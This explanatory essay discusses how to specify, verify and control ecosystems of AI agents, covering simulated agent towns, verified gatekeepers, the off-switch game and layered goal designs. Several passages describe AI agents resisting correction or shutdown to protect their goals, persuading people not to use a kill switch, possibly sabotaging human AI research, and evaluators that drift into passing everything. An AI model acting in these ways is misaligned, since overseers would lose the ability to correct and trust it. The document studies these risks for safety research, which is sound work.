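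### Rules at the point of contact

Unlike any individual agent's specification, an ecosystem-wide one would therefore need limits on totals across all agents, rules about what agents may pass to one another, and conditions for new agents to join. It would also have to establish who checks these rules, since an agent's owner may be the one breaking them.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested ways of enforcing rules between agents in a simulated town. They rebuilt an earlier simulation, Emergence World, in which agents could steal, fight and burn down buildings, and used only Grok agents as a worst case. In the original simulation, a town run by Grok agents lost all ten agents within four days, while towns run by other models turned out very differently.

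In their version, every action was a signed entry in a shared record. When a rule rejected harmful entries before they took effect, no crimes occurred in any run, and the system blocked 341 attempts over 18 runs. Signing the actions without enforcing anything made no difference. Punishment also had no visible effect on the agents that received it. In one study, the typical offender committed its next crime one simulated hour after a sanction.

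They then divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the central server. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its server let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against others. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Proof-carrying code has the same advantage, because each buyer runs its own checker.

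The evidence has limits. Two of the researchers designed the protocol they were testing, though they published their plans in advance and reported every run. The agents had no means of attacking the protocol. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed most of the offences. The rules covered only actions that a program can detect, such as theft, so they could not be used to identify permitted messages that were misleading.

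### The ascended economy

Even an economy without theft or fraud could fail. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes an imaginary firm that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the firm, which eventually sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every firm changed in this way, the economy could grow enormously while serving no human purpose.

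In the smallest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They can trade and expand forever without anyone wanting steel or robots, even if every delivery comes with a valid proof that the steel is pure and the robots work.

Alexander himself raises the objection that every firm should serve human demand, at least indirectly, because the first firms have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those firms, and so on. People should also be the shareholders at the end of every chain of ownership. A closed loop would then arise only by accident, but he points out that accidents do happen, as when two pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above 20 million dollars. Long chains are another danger, because each firm may fall slightly short in serving the one before it.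 If each link preserved 99 percent of the original purpose, a hundred links would preserve about 37 percent.

Alexander does not expect this future, mainly because he thinks superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build such an economy. The scenario is weak as a prediction but more useful as a test for specifications, because an economy can satisfy every contract in it and still fail the test. Chlipala's single factory has some protection because its orders come from people, but a zone of independent traders has no such link unless its ground rules create one.

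### A market that can't quite see what it is buying

Alexander's loops arise by accident. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how ordinary competition could produce something similar. In its economic model, each firm runs one machine, and software divides the machine's output between copies of the machine and goods for people. The best machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself and turns the rest of its output into goods. Occasionally, a small copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more copies. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets.

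If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain these errors. The price of machines that copy too much falls to zero, so firms have no reason to give them much electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines get the same electricity and the fastest copiers take over. The only stable outcome is then one where machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

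In the intermediate case, buyers see a measurement of how many copies a machine made, with some random error. Ely and Szentes prove that, surprisingly, the only stable outcome is again zero consumption for people, however small the error is.

A small cheat is hard to see, and it becomes hard to see faster than it becomes unprofitable. Suppose a machine makes 1 + d copies, and the measurement is never wrong by more than a. Suppose also that large errors are rarer than small ones, with a probability that falls in a straight line to zero at a, and that buyers scrap every copy whose measurement is too high for an honest machine. For d up to a, the chance of exposure is then d²/(2a²), and the cheating machines multiply each generation by

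(1 + d) × (1 − d²/(2a²)).

| Largest measurement error, a | Extra copies, d | Chance of exposure | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | −49.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | +0.005% |

Better measurement stops the larger cheats but always leaves room for a smaller one, which spreads more slowly. The most successful cheats double in number in about 140 generations when the error is 0.1, and in about 14,000 when it is 0.01. The theorem describes only where the market ends up, but a delay that long might matter more to people than the final outcome.

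The result also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability of an error fades smoothly to zero at the extremes. If all errors up to a maximum size a were equally likely, even a tiny cheat would risk exposure in proportion to its size, and scrapping the exposed copies could contain the cheating. Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single measurement. Records covering many generations would make a small but persistent excess easier to spot.

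*The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly to evolutionary arguments of this kind. It argues that people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders choose animals, so even a ruthless market may favour docile ones. But it accepts that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. An ecosystem with few people inside it comes close to that condition, so people would have to make their choice mainly through the specification.

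Proof-carrying code addresses the problem Ely and Szentes raise better than closer monitoring does. A proof that a machine never makes more than one copy has no random error, and no such proof exists for a machine that makes 1.0001 copies. For that property, the buyer is back in the case where the market can work. The buyer still depends on imperfect measurements if the policy leaves a property out, or if the machine is a learned model about which nobody can prove anything useful.

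Chlipala hopes that verified exchange will create a "global marketplace for agent self-improvement", in which even competitors can safely buy one another's best ideas. This would probably speed up progress, because a buyer can install a proven module at once instead of spending weeks testing it. But a module that exploits a gap in a widely used policy would spread just as quickly. The event-stream attacker had to wait for Copay's developers to release a new version of the wallet, whereas agents that trust the same policy could all install such a module within minutes.

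## Who could write a specification for a whole ecosystem?

Whoever specifies an ecosystem has to write rules for its agents' combined effects, their exchanges with each other and their dealings with people. In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala argues that AI will make most work of this kind easier, but not the hardest part.

### When the users are programs

Finding out what people want is slow. Chlipala recalls a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked him for faster horses. A customer may have only a vague idea of what a product is for and not know what engineers can build or at what cost. Developers used to try to settle everything in long documents before writing code. Many now show users a working program early, because people notice missing cases more easily when they have something to try.

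Evolution put little pressure on human minds to be easy to read. Chlipala thinks it may even have favoured some opacity, since impressive qualities are harder to fake when nobody knows what will impress. A program, by contrast, must have an exact meaning for a computer to run it, which is why the factory's scheduler can take the requirements for a new program from its own rules.

*Simpler User Interfaces in an AI Future*, another of Chlipala's essays, extends the argument to how users operate a system. An airliner has more sensors and controls than a pilot can keep in mind, so designers choose which ones to put in the cockpit. A complete specification would have to cover whether the pilot will notice and understand them. Software can work from a plain list of every sensor and control, and it doesn't need interfaces that follow fashion. Chlipala believes such interfaces account for a modest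 share of today's costs.

Developers who have the source code of the programs that use a service can also prove facts about the service and those programs together, such as a minimum output for the whole group. For programs that don't exist yet, developers can publish a formal specification of acceptable use and void the warranty for any program that breaks it. This settles who is to blame for a failure, but to prevent one, the service would have to reject programs that come without a proof that they comply.

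### Clusters and gatekeepers

Chlipala expects AI agents to form clusters in which only a few programs, the gatekeepers, deal with people. If a cluster had 1,000 programs and ten were gatekeepers, developers would need to gather requirements in the slow, traditional way only for those ten. They could derive the requirements for the other 990 from existing code and specifications. Chlipala accepts that the work on gatekeepers may become harder than it is now.

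He concedes that the specification for the whole ecosystem is as hard to write as ever, so his claim is about the share of engineering effort. Read that way, it is plausible. That share matters less for safety, because the other specifications derive from the overall one, which is no easier to write. The main advantage he can offer is that people can write the overall specification while they are still designing the ecosystem, instead of working out afterwards what a crowd of agents is trying to do.

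### Do harmful effects stay inside a cluster?

Gatekeepers control what a cluster communicates, but a cluster also affects people through the land, power and materials it uses. Suppose a cluster buys most of the copper on the market. Its gatekeepers deal politely with a single broker and every program meets its specification, yet the cost of wiring a house doubles. The factory's emissions are fairly easy to write rules about because they have to pass through its walls. It is harder to write rules about a cluster's effect on the price of copper, which doesn't pass through any such boundary.

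A commenter on Chlipala's essay *rewrite all the code all the time* objects that his "bubbles" of automated activity leave out externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) and the work of keeping a bubble in order. The commenter also says the world is becoming more standardised but more convoluted and surprising. Chlipala replied that wider use of AI might reduce this tendency, partly because surprises make AI harder to apply. He meant surprises for the AI systems, and he expects people to find such a world bewildering. He didn't address externalities, and an economy that is perfectly predictable to the agents inside it could still price people out of copper.

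### Does copying a specification copy its mistakes?

A team that copies another team's requirements also copies any errors in them and loses a way of noticing those errors. When two teams write requirements separately, a disagreement between them can expose an error, but copied requirements will agree whether or not the original was right.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. One AI agent turned the entry rules for clinical trials, such as age limits, into a formal specification, and another wrote a program to meet it. When both agents received the same ready-made list of facts, the program passed verification at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each agent read the original text for itself, with the same small model in both roles, the program passed for only 54 of 91. In 24 cases the agents extracted contradictory limits, and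 in 13 one agent missed something the other found.

The 59 percent agreement rate does not measure accuracy. Maji told the first agent to read the text literally and the second to infer limits that the text only implied, so some disagreement was likely. In another configuration, the verifier passed one program because the second agent had called the first agent's specification instead of working out the rules itself.

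A rule that is right in one place can also be wrong when copied to another. For example, it may be safe to store a certain solvent outdoors at a factory in a cold climate, but an agent that copied this rule to a second factory in a desert would create a hazard.

Some rules can't be copied directly. "Nothing toxic leaks out" applies to the whole factory, but an agent writing a valve controller needs a rule about the valve. Someone has to divide the overall rule into rules for valves, filters and storage. Chlipala's argument holds up well here, because agents can propose a division and a proof checker can check whether those rules together imply the overall one.

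### Web browsers and PDF files

Chlipala cites the web browser as a system whose requirements already exist in writing. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues that nobody has a precise and coherent account of everything a browser should do, so engineers wouldn't know what to prove about one. It says they could verify the GCC compiler with enough money, because they know what a correct compiler does.

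Galois learned this from PDF, which it spent several years trying to formalise. PDF has a well-maintained standard, and many programs read it. But when a file won't open, people tend to blame the program, so every program tries to repair faulty files, and each does it a little differently. Galois could not tell whether most files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. Its finished specification didn't match how real programs read PDFs, and it didn't define how they should.

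An ecosystem without people might avoid some of this, because a program can reject a malformed file without annoying anyone. But programs can also have an incentive to be lenient. In a zone of competing traders, an agent that accepts slightly malformed orders will win business from one that rejects them. The ground rules would have to forbid leniency, which is easier in a cluster with a single owner.

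Galois predicts that once proofs take little effort, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel (the core of an operating system) and then get stuck deciding what all other software should do. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, also expects the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, but counts this as progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. For example, the seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

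The two views are compatible. Kleppmann's examples are a kernel, a compiler and a cryptographic protocol, all kinds of system that Galois considers naturally easy to specify. Even for such systems, the specification can become the larger job, as it did when agents rebuilt the CompCert compiler in Lean.

Kleppmann thinks AI can also help by translating between ordinary and formal language, and calls the risk of losing subtleties manageable. Chlipala trusts ordinary language less. He discusses a template for requirements in which a vending machine must, while stock remains, dispense a product when a customer presses the product's button and inserts "payment equal to the cost". The template gives "while" and "when" exact meanings, but the rest is still English. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a customer who pays too much, so a machine that kept the money and dispensed nothing would comply.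 Chlipala's test, which is to imagine that a bitter competitor will implement the specification, would expose this gap.

### The case that formal verification is overrated

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that around a million developers use. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that people expect far too much of formal verification for AI safety.

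His first objection is that even a small language model has a few billion learned numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, so the conclusions might not apply to the actual model.

He also argues that a proof about the real world needs a mathematical model of the world, which only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. He would rather people list their worries and examine each threat directly. He is particularly scathing about a proposal to require proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is safe for humans. Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he says such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

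His last objection is to plans to have AI write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He favours the software but doubts it can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks restricting AI to tools is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and carrying out the answer.

Chlipala's ecosystem already consists of agents, so the more serious doubt is whether it can compete. A cluster that admits only programs with readable specifications may lose its customers to a rival that uses neural networks and makes the same goods for half the price. Chlipala expects verified search to be efficient enough to win, but nobody has shown this outside a few areas such as cryptographic code.

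### World model, specification and verifier

The approach that Hatfield-Dodds criticises comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is David Dalrymple. It combines three parts:

1. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

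Without a world model, people can specify only what a program outputs, such as "the valve receives the command to close." Proving an outcome, such as "the river stays clean," requires a description of the valve, the pipe and the river.

The model can list a range of things people might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids the need for an accurate theory of human behaviour, but a wide range may leave the system with very little it can safely do.

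The model can also be uncertain. Suppose the chance that it is wrong on any given day, if it has been right until then, is at most ε. A system that is safe according to the model will then really be safe for n days with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 69 percent for ten years and about 2.6 percent for a century. These are minimums, and the real chances could be much higher, but an ecosystem meant to run indefinitely would need an extremely good model or a way to correct it. The paper recommends monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

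*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the complaint that this only moves the problem. It argues that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where others can challenge them. That is fair, but the assumptions are still just as hard to get right. The DNA example shows how much depends on the wording. The paper also mentions a more modest goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly build that now, since the machine only has to compare each sequence with a list, but it would not stop a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

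### What if the agents are neural networks?

A neural network has an exact meaning in Chlipala's sense, because a computer can run it. But that meaning consists of billions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can tell from them what the network is for. If the factory's scheduler is a neural network that needs a faster replacement, the only requirement an agent can take from it is to produce the same schedules, including any mistakes. This is one of Chlipala's reasons for preferring other methods.

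Engineers can sometimes specify the system around a network rather than the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car. People can define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image.

Suppose a network controls the inlet of a waste tank that overflows at 1,000 litres. Each minute it may let in up to 50 litres. A simple verified switch, which the network can't override, keeps the inlet shut for any minute that begins with more than 900 litres in the tank. If the tank starts with no more than 950 litres, it never holds more than that:

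- If a minute begins with 900 litres or less, it ends with at most 950.
- If it begins with between 900 and 950, the inlet is shut and the level can't rise.

This proof works whatever the network does. The 50 litres to spare even allow for a gauge that reads somewhat too low.

When a simple switch isn't enough, engineers can look for a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every dangerous state, and no step may take B from zero or less to above zero. If all three conditions hold, the system can never reach a dangerous state. For the tank, B is the level minus 950. For a complicated system, AI can search for B by training a second network, while a small trusted program checks the conditions.

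The third condition depends on how the controller behaves, so without a switch the checker has to analyze the controller's learned parameters. That is feasible for small networks, but the objection about size still applies to a language model with billions of parameters. A guard also needs something definite to control, such as a valve it can hold shut. There is no equivalent for a sales agent that gives customers subtly bad advice.

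### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". These gatekeepers would check what an AI system does, whereas Chlipala's gatekeepers are the programs that deal with people.

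In May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis with different aims. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that AI had improved faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building open-source tools that let AI agents produce verified software and models at scale. Dalrymple, then the director, had explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

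The new aims are narrower in that they no longer depend on governments agreeing to put all powerful AI behind such checks. They also put more weight on specifications. Ammann writes that as proof-writing grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds research on helping people write and audit specifications. It also covers how groups with different preferences could agree on an acceptable level of risk, for example through public deliberation or mathematical bargaining rules.

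### "Do not harm the people the factory serves"

The factory's founders might want this as their main rule. No single formula captures it, but they can divide it into parts, some of which are easy to formalise.

| Part of the rule | Can the founders formalise it? | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of listed substances stay below set limits | Yes | Accurate sensors |
| Every customer gets the goods or a refusal within 30 days | Yes | A definition of an acceptable refusal |
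| No other substance makes anyone ill | Only with a model of the human body | Toxicology that may not exist yet |
| The goods are safe in use | Partly | A list of the ways people might use them |
| Sales agents don't manipulate customers | Hardly | Human judgement of individual cases |
| No group bears an unfair share of the risk | Only after people agree on what is fair | A political decision |

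The third part is difficult even with a perfect model of physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

The founders could train a neural network to predict toxicity and write "the network rates the substance as safe" into the specification. The paper allows for such learned components. But the factory's agents would then search for cheap processes that pass this test, and some will be cheap because they use a harmful substance that the network wrongly rates as safe. The network therefore has to be more accurate as the search becomes more thorough.

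Another possibility is to limit the total harm without listing its causes. Ammann mentions an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm if the factory acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ,

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose they set δ at one in a million per customer per year. With 500,000 customers, the rule permits one extra case of harm every two years on average. If the factory and its offspring grow to serve 50 million people, the same rule permits 50 cases a year. The founders would have to decide in advance whether they meant to limit the risk to each person or the total.

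The meaning of "doing nothing" also changes over time. Suppose 1,000 customers come to depend on a medicine from the factory and would fall ill if deliveries stopped. A new process that made 900 of them ill would then be less harmful than doing nothing, so the rule would allow it. It might be better to compare a new process with the safest one the factory already has, though the founders would then have to define "safest".

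No single profession could write all of this. Engineers can write the rules for valves and deadlines, and toxicologists can supply much of the model of the body. The people who would live with the factory should decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

### Finding mistakes before anyone relies on the specification

A verifier alone is little help with a bad specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that an AI model wrote for a short program that swaps capital and small letters. The verifier accepted it even though it was inadequate in two ways, and also accepted an empty specification, which required nothing.

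*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts methods from software testing to look for mistakes in specifications. One method is to damage a program on purpose and see whether the specification catches the damage. In the letter-swapping example, the model's specification caught 12 of 33 damaged versions and an exact one caught 31. The empty one scored 3, but only because the verifier couldn't complete a proof about the altered code. The score can rank specifications, but it doesn't show what to repair.

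A similar test needs only a few examples of correct answers, not a program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes using it on a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The test replaced the right answer with an empty list, which the specification wrongly accepted. Across the whole set, the automated tests found five mislabelled or inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

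Lahiri stresses that only the user can supply the correct answers. To keep its questions to a minimum, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 percent of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and the developers presumably knew what they wanted. But Galois reports that its clients, when asked whether a large system should allow some behaviour, often reply that they have never thought about it.

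Researchers can reduce the need for human answers by having AI models formalise the same text many times and comparing the results. A simple vote among the results is unreliable because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must find the last place where a list decreases, or return −1 if it never does. In 30 attempts by one model, the most common version wrongly allowed −1 for every list and got eight votes, while the correct version got five.

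Their remedy is to make the model write the specification twice, in two artificial languages. A program builds both languages from fragments of the model's earlier attempts, cut up differently for each, so that the model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Among accepted specifications that allowed all the known correct answers, the method's rejected 98.6 percent of buggy programs on one set of programming problems and 96.2 percent on another. The best alternative method's rejected 92.8 and 78.3 percent. When the two versions differ, the original text is sometimes ambiguous, which is useful to know.

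These methods work well for short, self-contained problems, and a cluster's agents could use them on most of the specifications they derive. But Dai and colleagues compare formal versions of a text with one another. If the founders' text leaves out a toxic substance, two perfect translations will both leave it out, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

To find omissions, the founders could actually run Chlipala's competitor test before the factory opens. They could ask AI agents to design the most harmful factory that still meets the specification, fix the gaps this exposes, and repeat. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes something similar, with AI systems criticising specifications and producing cases where two candidate specifications differ. Agents that know chemistry well might well notice the missing substance, but they would not notice one that nobody yet knows to be toxic.

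## Should the specification stay fixed, and who could change it?

An AI ecosystem that can rewrite its own specification may gradually drop the rules that cost it money. Making the specification impossible to change would prevent this, but it would also preserve every mistake the founders made when they wrote it.

One real mistake of this kind involved chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burn nor poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Founders who wrote their list of toxic substances in 1950 would have had no reason to include CFCs. If nobody could change the list, the factory and all its offspring could still release them today.

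A specification can change without drifting, but only if the right people control the change. Letting the system revise its own standards has gone wrong in experiments. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system's skills and its evaluator changed together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points that anchored the evaluator, the evaluator's measure for written reports passed almost everything, while a separate score for the system's skills improved. Pu and colleagues therefore distinguish between people authorising a change in requirements and a system redefining success for itself as it improves.

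### Why an agent might protect its goal

A sorting program won't resist changes to its specification, but an agent that plans ahead to achieve a goal might. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. That change would be disastrous according to the agent's original goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, good or bad.

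Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made this precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showing that the outcome depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a factory agent's goal is to fill orders, and it expects to fill 1,000. It could replace this goal with one that awards a million points whatever happens, but it would then fill no orders.

An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have at that point expects a million points if it changes its goal and 1,000 if it doesn't, so it makes the change. An agent that judges the future by its present goal expects no orders if it changes its goal and 1,000 if it doesn't, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that leaves self-modification out of its forecasts. It may change its goal by accident, because it doesn't distinguish actions that preserve the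 goal from those that don't.

An agent that uses its present goal is the natural choice for preventing drift, but it may also resist correction. Suppose the founders learn that CFCs damage the ozone layer and want to ban them, which would cut the orders the factory can fill from 1,000 to 900. If the agent's only goal is to fill orders, it does better by stopping the founders from making the change.

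These results concern idealised agents that reason perfectly. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar results hold for improvement mechanisms based on language models that revise themselves many times.

### Would an AI system want a better successor?

Goal protection may give an AI system a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a capable system would have the same reason as people to worry about a more capable successor. If the successor had different goals, it would compete with its maker for resources and probably win. Salib says that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors. His argument requires only that the system act as if it had goals.

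Salib argues that the first system may fail to pass on its values even if it copies its objective into the second, because a trained system may not pursue the objective its trainers wrote. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it makes them by bending metal. It may learn to value bending metal for its own sake. If it trains a successor on the same paper clip objective, the successor may discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first system's values it wastes metal that could have been bent.

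Something like this has happened in a small experiment. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a world where each chest required a key and there were more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys as well as chests.

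Exact copies don't necessarily avoid the problem, because a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" makes each copy a competitor. Salib thinks faster hardware would be a less risky improvement for the system, though even that might change its priorities. Faster hardware might also require a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

Whether the system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can understand the risk from misaligned AI, few can advance the state of the art and nobody has solved alignment. A system at roughly human level would then decline to improve itself further until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off, at least if AI systems could influence it. Competition between them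 might still force improvement, but he thinks they could cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research into more capable AI.

AI agents now do much of the work on their successors, as when Claude Sonnet 5 improved the behaviour of a more capable model. This doesn't refute Salib, because people chose the task, and he excludes tools without a sense of their own goals. But it does make restraint by AI systems a poor safeguard, because, as he acknowledges, people can keep improving AI with systems that never acquire the relevant fear.

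A verifiable specification would remove the reason for restraint in one case. An agent might have no goal except to follow the written specification and do well on the written objective. If it has a proof that its successor follows the same specification, it loses nothing by being replaced. The factory's scheduler could be such an agent.

A learned agent is different because it may value things the specification doesn't mention. Suppose the scheduler is a neural network that learned to value busy machines, because during training busy machines usually meant punctual deliveries. A successor could meet every rule and deliver faster while leaving machines idle. The proof would not cover the old scheduler's preference for busy machines. If the old scheduler helped to choose the successor, it might pick a compliant one that also kept machines busy. Drift could then continue in everything the specification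 doesn't cover.

Methods that could verify learned goals would close this gap, but they would also help a misaligned system pass on its own goals. In Salib's account, a system that can align its successors has no reason to pause. He adds that if alignment is easy enough that AI systems are likely to solve it, people will probably solve it soon too. That is somewhat reassuring, provided that people solve it first and use the solution.

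### Russell's case against fixed objectives

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that people can't write down everything they care about, and that a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing an incomplete objective. He had earlier pointed out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if the objective includes cost but not the ozone layer, the system may choose the cheapest process no matter how much CFC it releases.

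Chlipala's specification avoids part of this criticism. It limits what every version may do, and a separate objective defines what to optimise. A system only has to stay within the limits, so it has no reason to pursue them to extremes. But anything that neither the limits nor the objective mentions is still unprotected.

Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty could give it a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which Russell co-wrote, analyses this idea.

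Suppose an agent is considering a new process for the factory. It can run the process, drop it, or propose it to a person who may switch the agent off. Let U be the value of the process to people, which the agent doesn't know. Running it is worth U, and dropping it is worth 0. If the person knows U and chooses well, proposing it is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, therefore,

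E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the agent's best choice without asking. Asking is never worse, and is strictly better when the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the process is worth 100 if it helps and −80 if it harms. If the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it helps, running it without asking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, because the person will stop the process if it is harmful.

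A real person may make the wrong decision. If that happens with probability e, asking is worth 60 × (1 − e) − 32 × e, or 60 − 92e, which is more than 28 only if e is below about 35 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Agent's confidence that the process helps | Value of running it | Value of asking a person who is always right | Error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile |
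|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −44 | 20 | 24% |
| 60% | 28 | 60 | 35% |
| 90% | 82 | 90 | 8% |
| 99% | 98.2 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

In the top row, the agent would drop the process if it couldn't ask. In the bottom row, it gains nothing by asking, and any chance of human error makes asking worse than not asking. Delay has a similar effect. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 1, an agent that is 99 percent confident will not ask even a perfect judge.

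The agent therefore accepts correction when it is unsure and thinks people know better. It may not accept correction when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to stop it. An agent trained on the chemistry of 1950 would have been very confident that CFCs were harmless. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in an agent's starting assumptions can leave it with no reason to obey a shutdown command.

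Russell's design also has a fixed part, since the machine can't revise its aim of satisfying human preferences. Someone also has to decide how it should interpret people's behaviour and whose preferences count. A proof checker would be of little use here, because nobody can prove that a program satisfies preferences it hasn't learned yet.

An ecosystem could use uncertain agents inside hard limits. The founders might specify that a red button cuts the factory's power within a second, and engineers could prove that the circuit does this, using the same method as for the waste tank's inlet. The button would work whatever the agents believed about it. The agents could still persuade people not to press it, or move production to a second factory that it doesn't control, so the specification would need rules about those too.

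### A fixed core with changeable goals

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a compromise for personal AI agents. Each agent has five layers of goals, from G₀ to G₄. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but can't override it. For the factory, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Yang's description | Example for the factory |
|---|---|---|
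| G₀ | Unchangeable safety constitution | Nothing toxic leaks out |
| G₁ | Founding mission | Supply useful goods |
| G₂ | Owner's goal | Concentrate on medical equipment |
| G₃ | Improvement goal drawn from experience | Use less energy per item |
| G₄ | Current task | Fill tonight's orders |

The agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself only if the subgoal fits within the higher goals, needs no new permissions, has a measurable result, has a limit on time or money, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the agent's maximum autonomy or its effects on the outside world.

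A separate system enforces all this from a different administrative account. It holds the rules, the hidden tests, the audit log, the resource limits and the shutdown channel, none of which the agent can change. If a rule is missing or the evaluator's result is uncertain, the system refuses the request. A change that reduces the agent's authority can take effect immediately, but one that expands it needs approval. The system keeps the last version known to work and accepts a new version only if it can restore an old one.

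Yang also has a rule for agents that combine parts of two parent agents. The new agent may have only permissions that both parents had and the owner has approved. If one parent can buy chemicals and operate valves, and the other can operate valves and write to customers, the new agent can at most operate valves. This would stop a factory's descendants from gradually collecting powers, but two agents could still combine their abilities by talking to each other.

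The proposed design has not been implemented. Lower layers can correct only some mistakes in its unchangeable layer. If the founders don't ban CFCs in G₀, the owner can still ban them in G₂, since a ban only narrows what G₀ allows. But if G₀ requires the factory to treat its waste water with a certain disinfectant, and doctors later discover that the disinfectant causes cancer, no lower layer can remove the requirement. An unchangeable core is therefore safer if it consists of a few prohibitions, with duties to act placed in layers that someone can revise.

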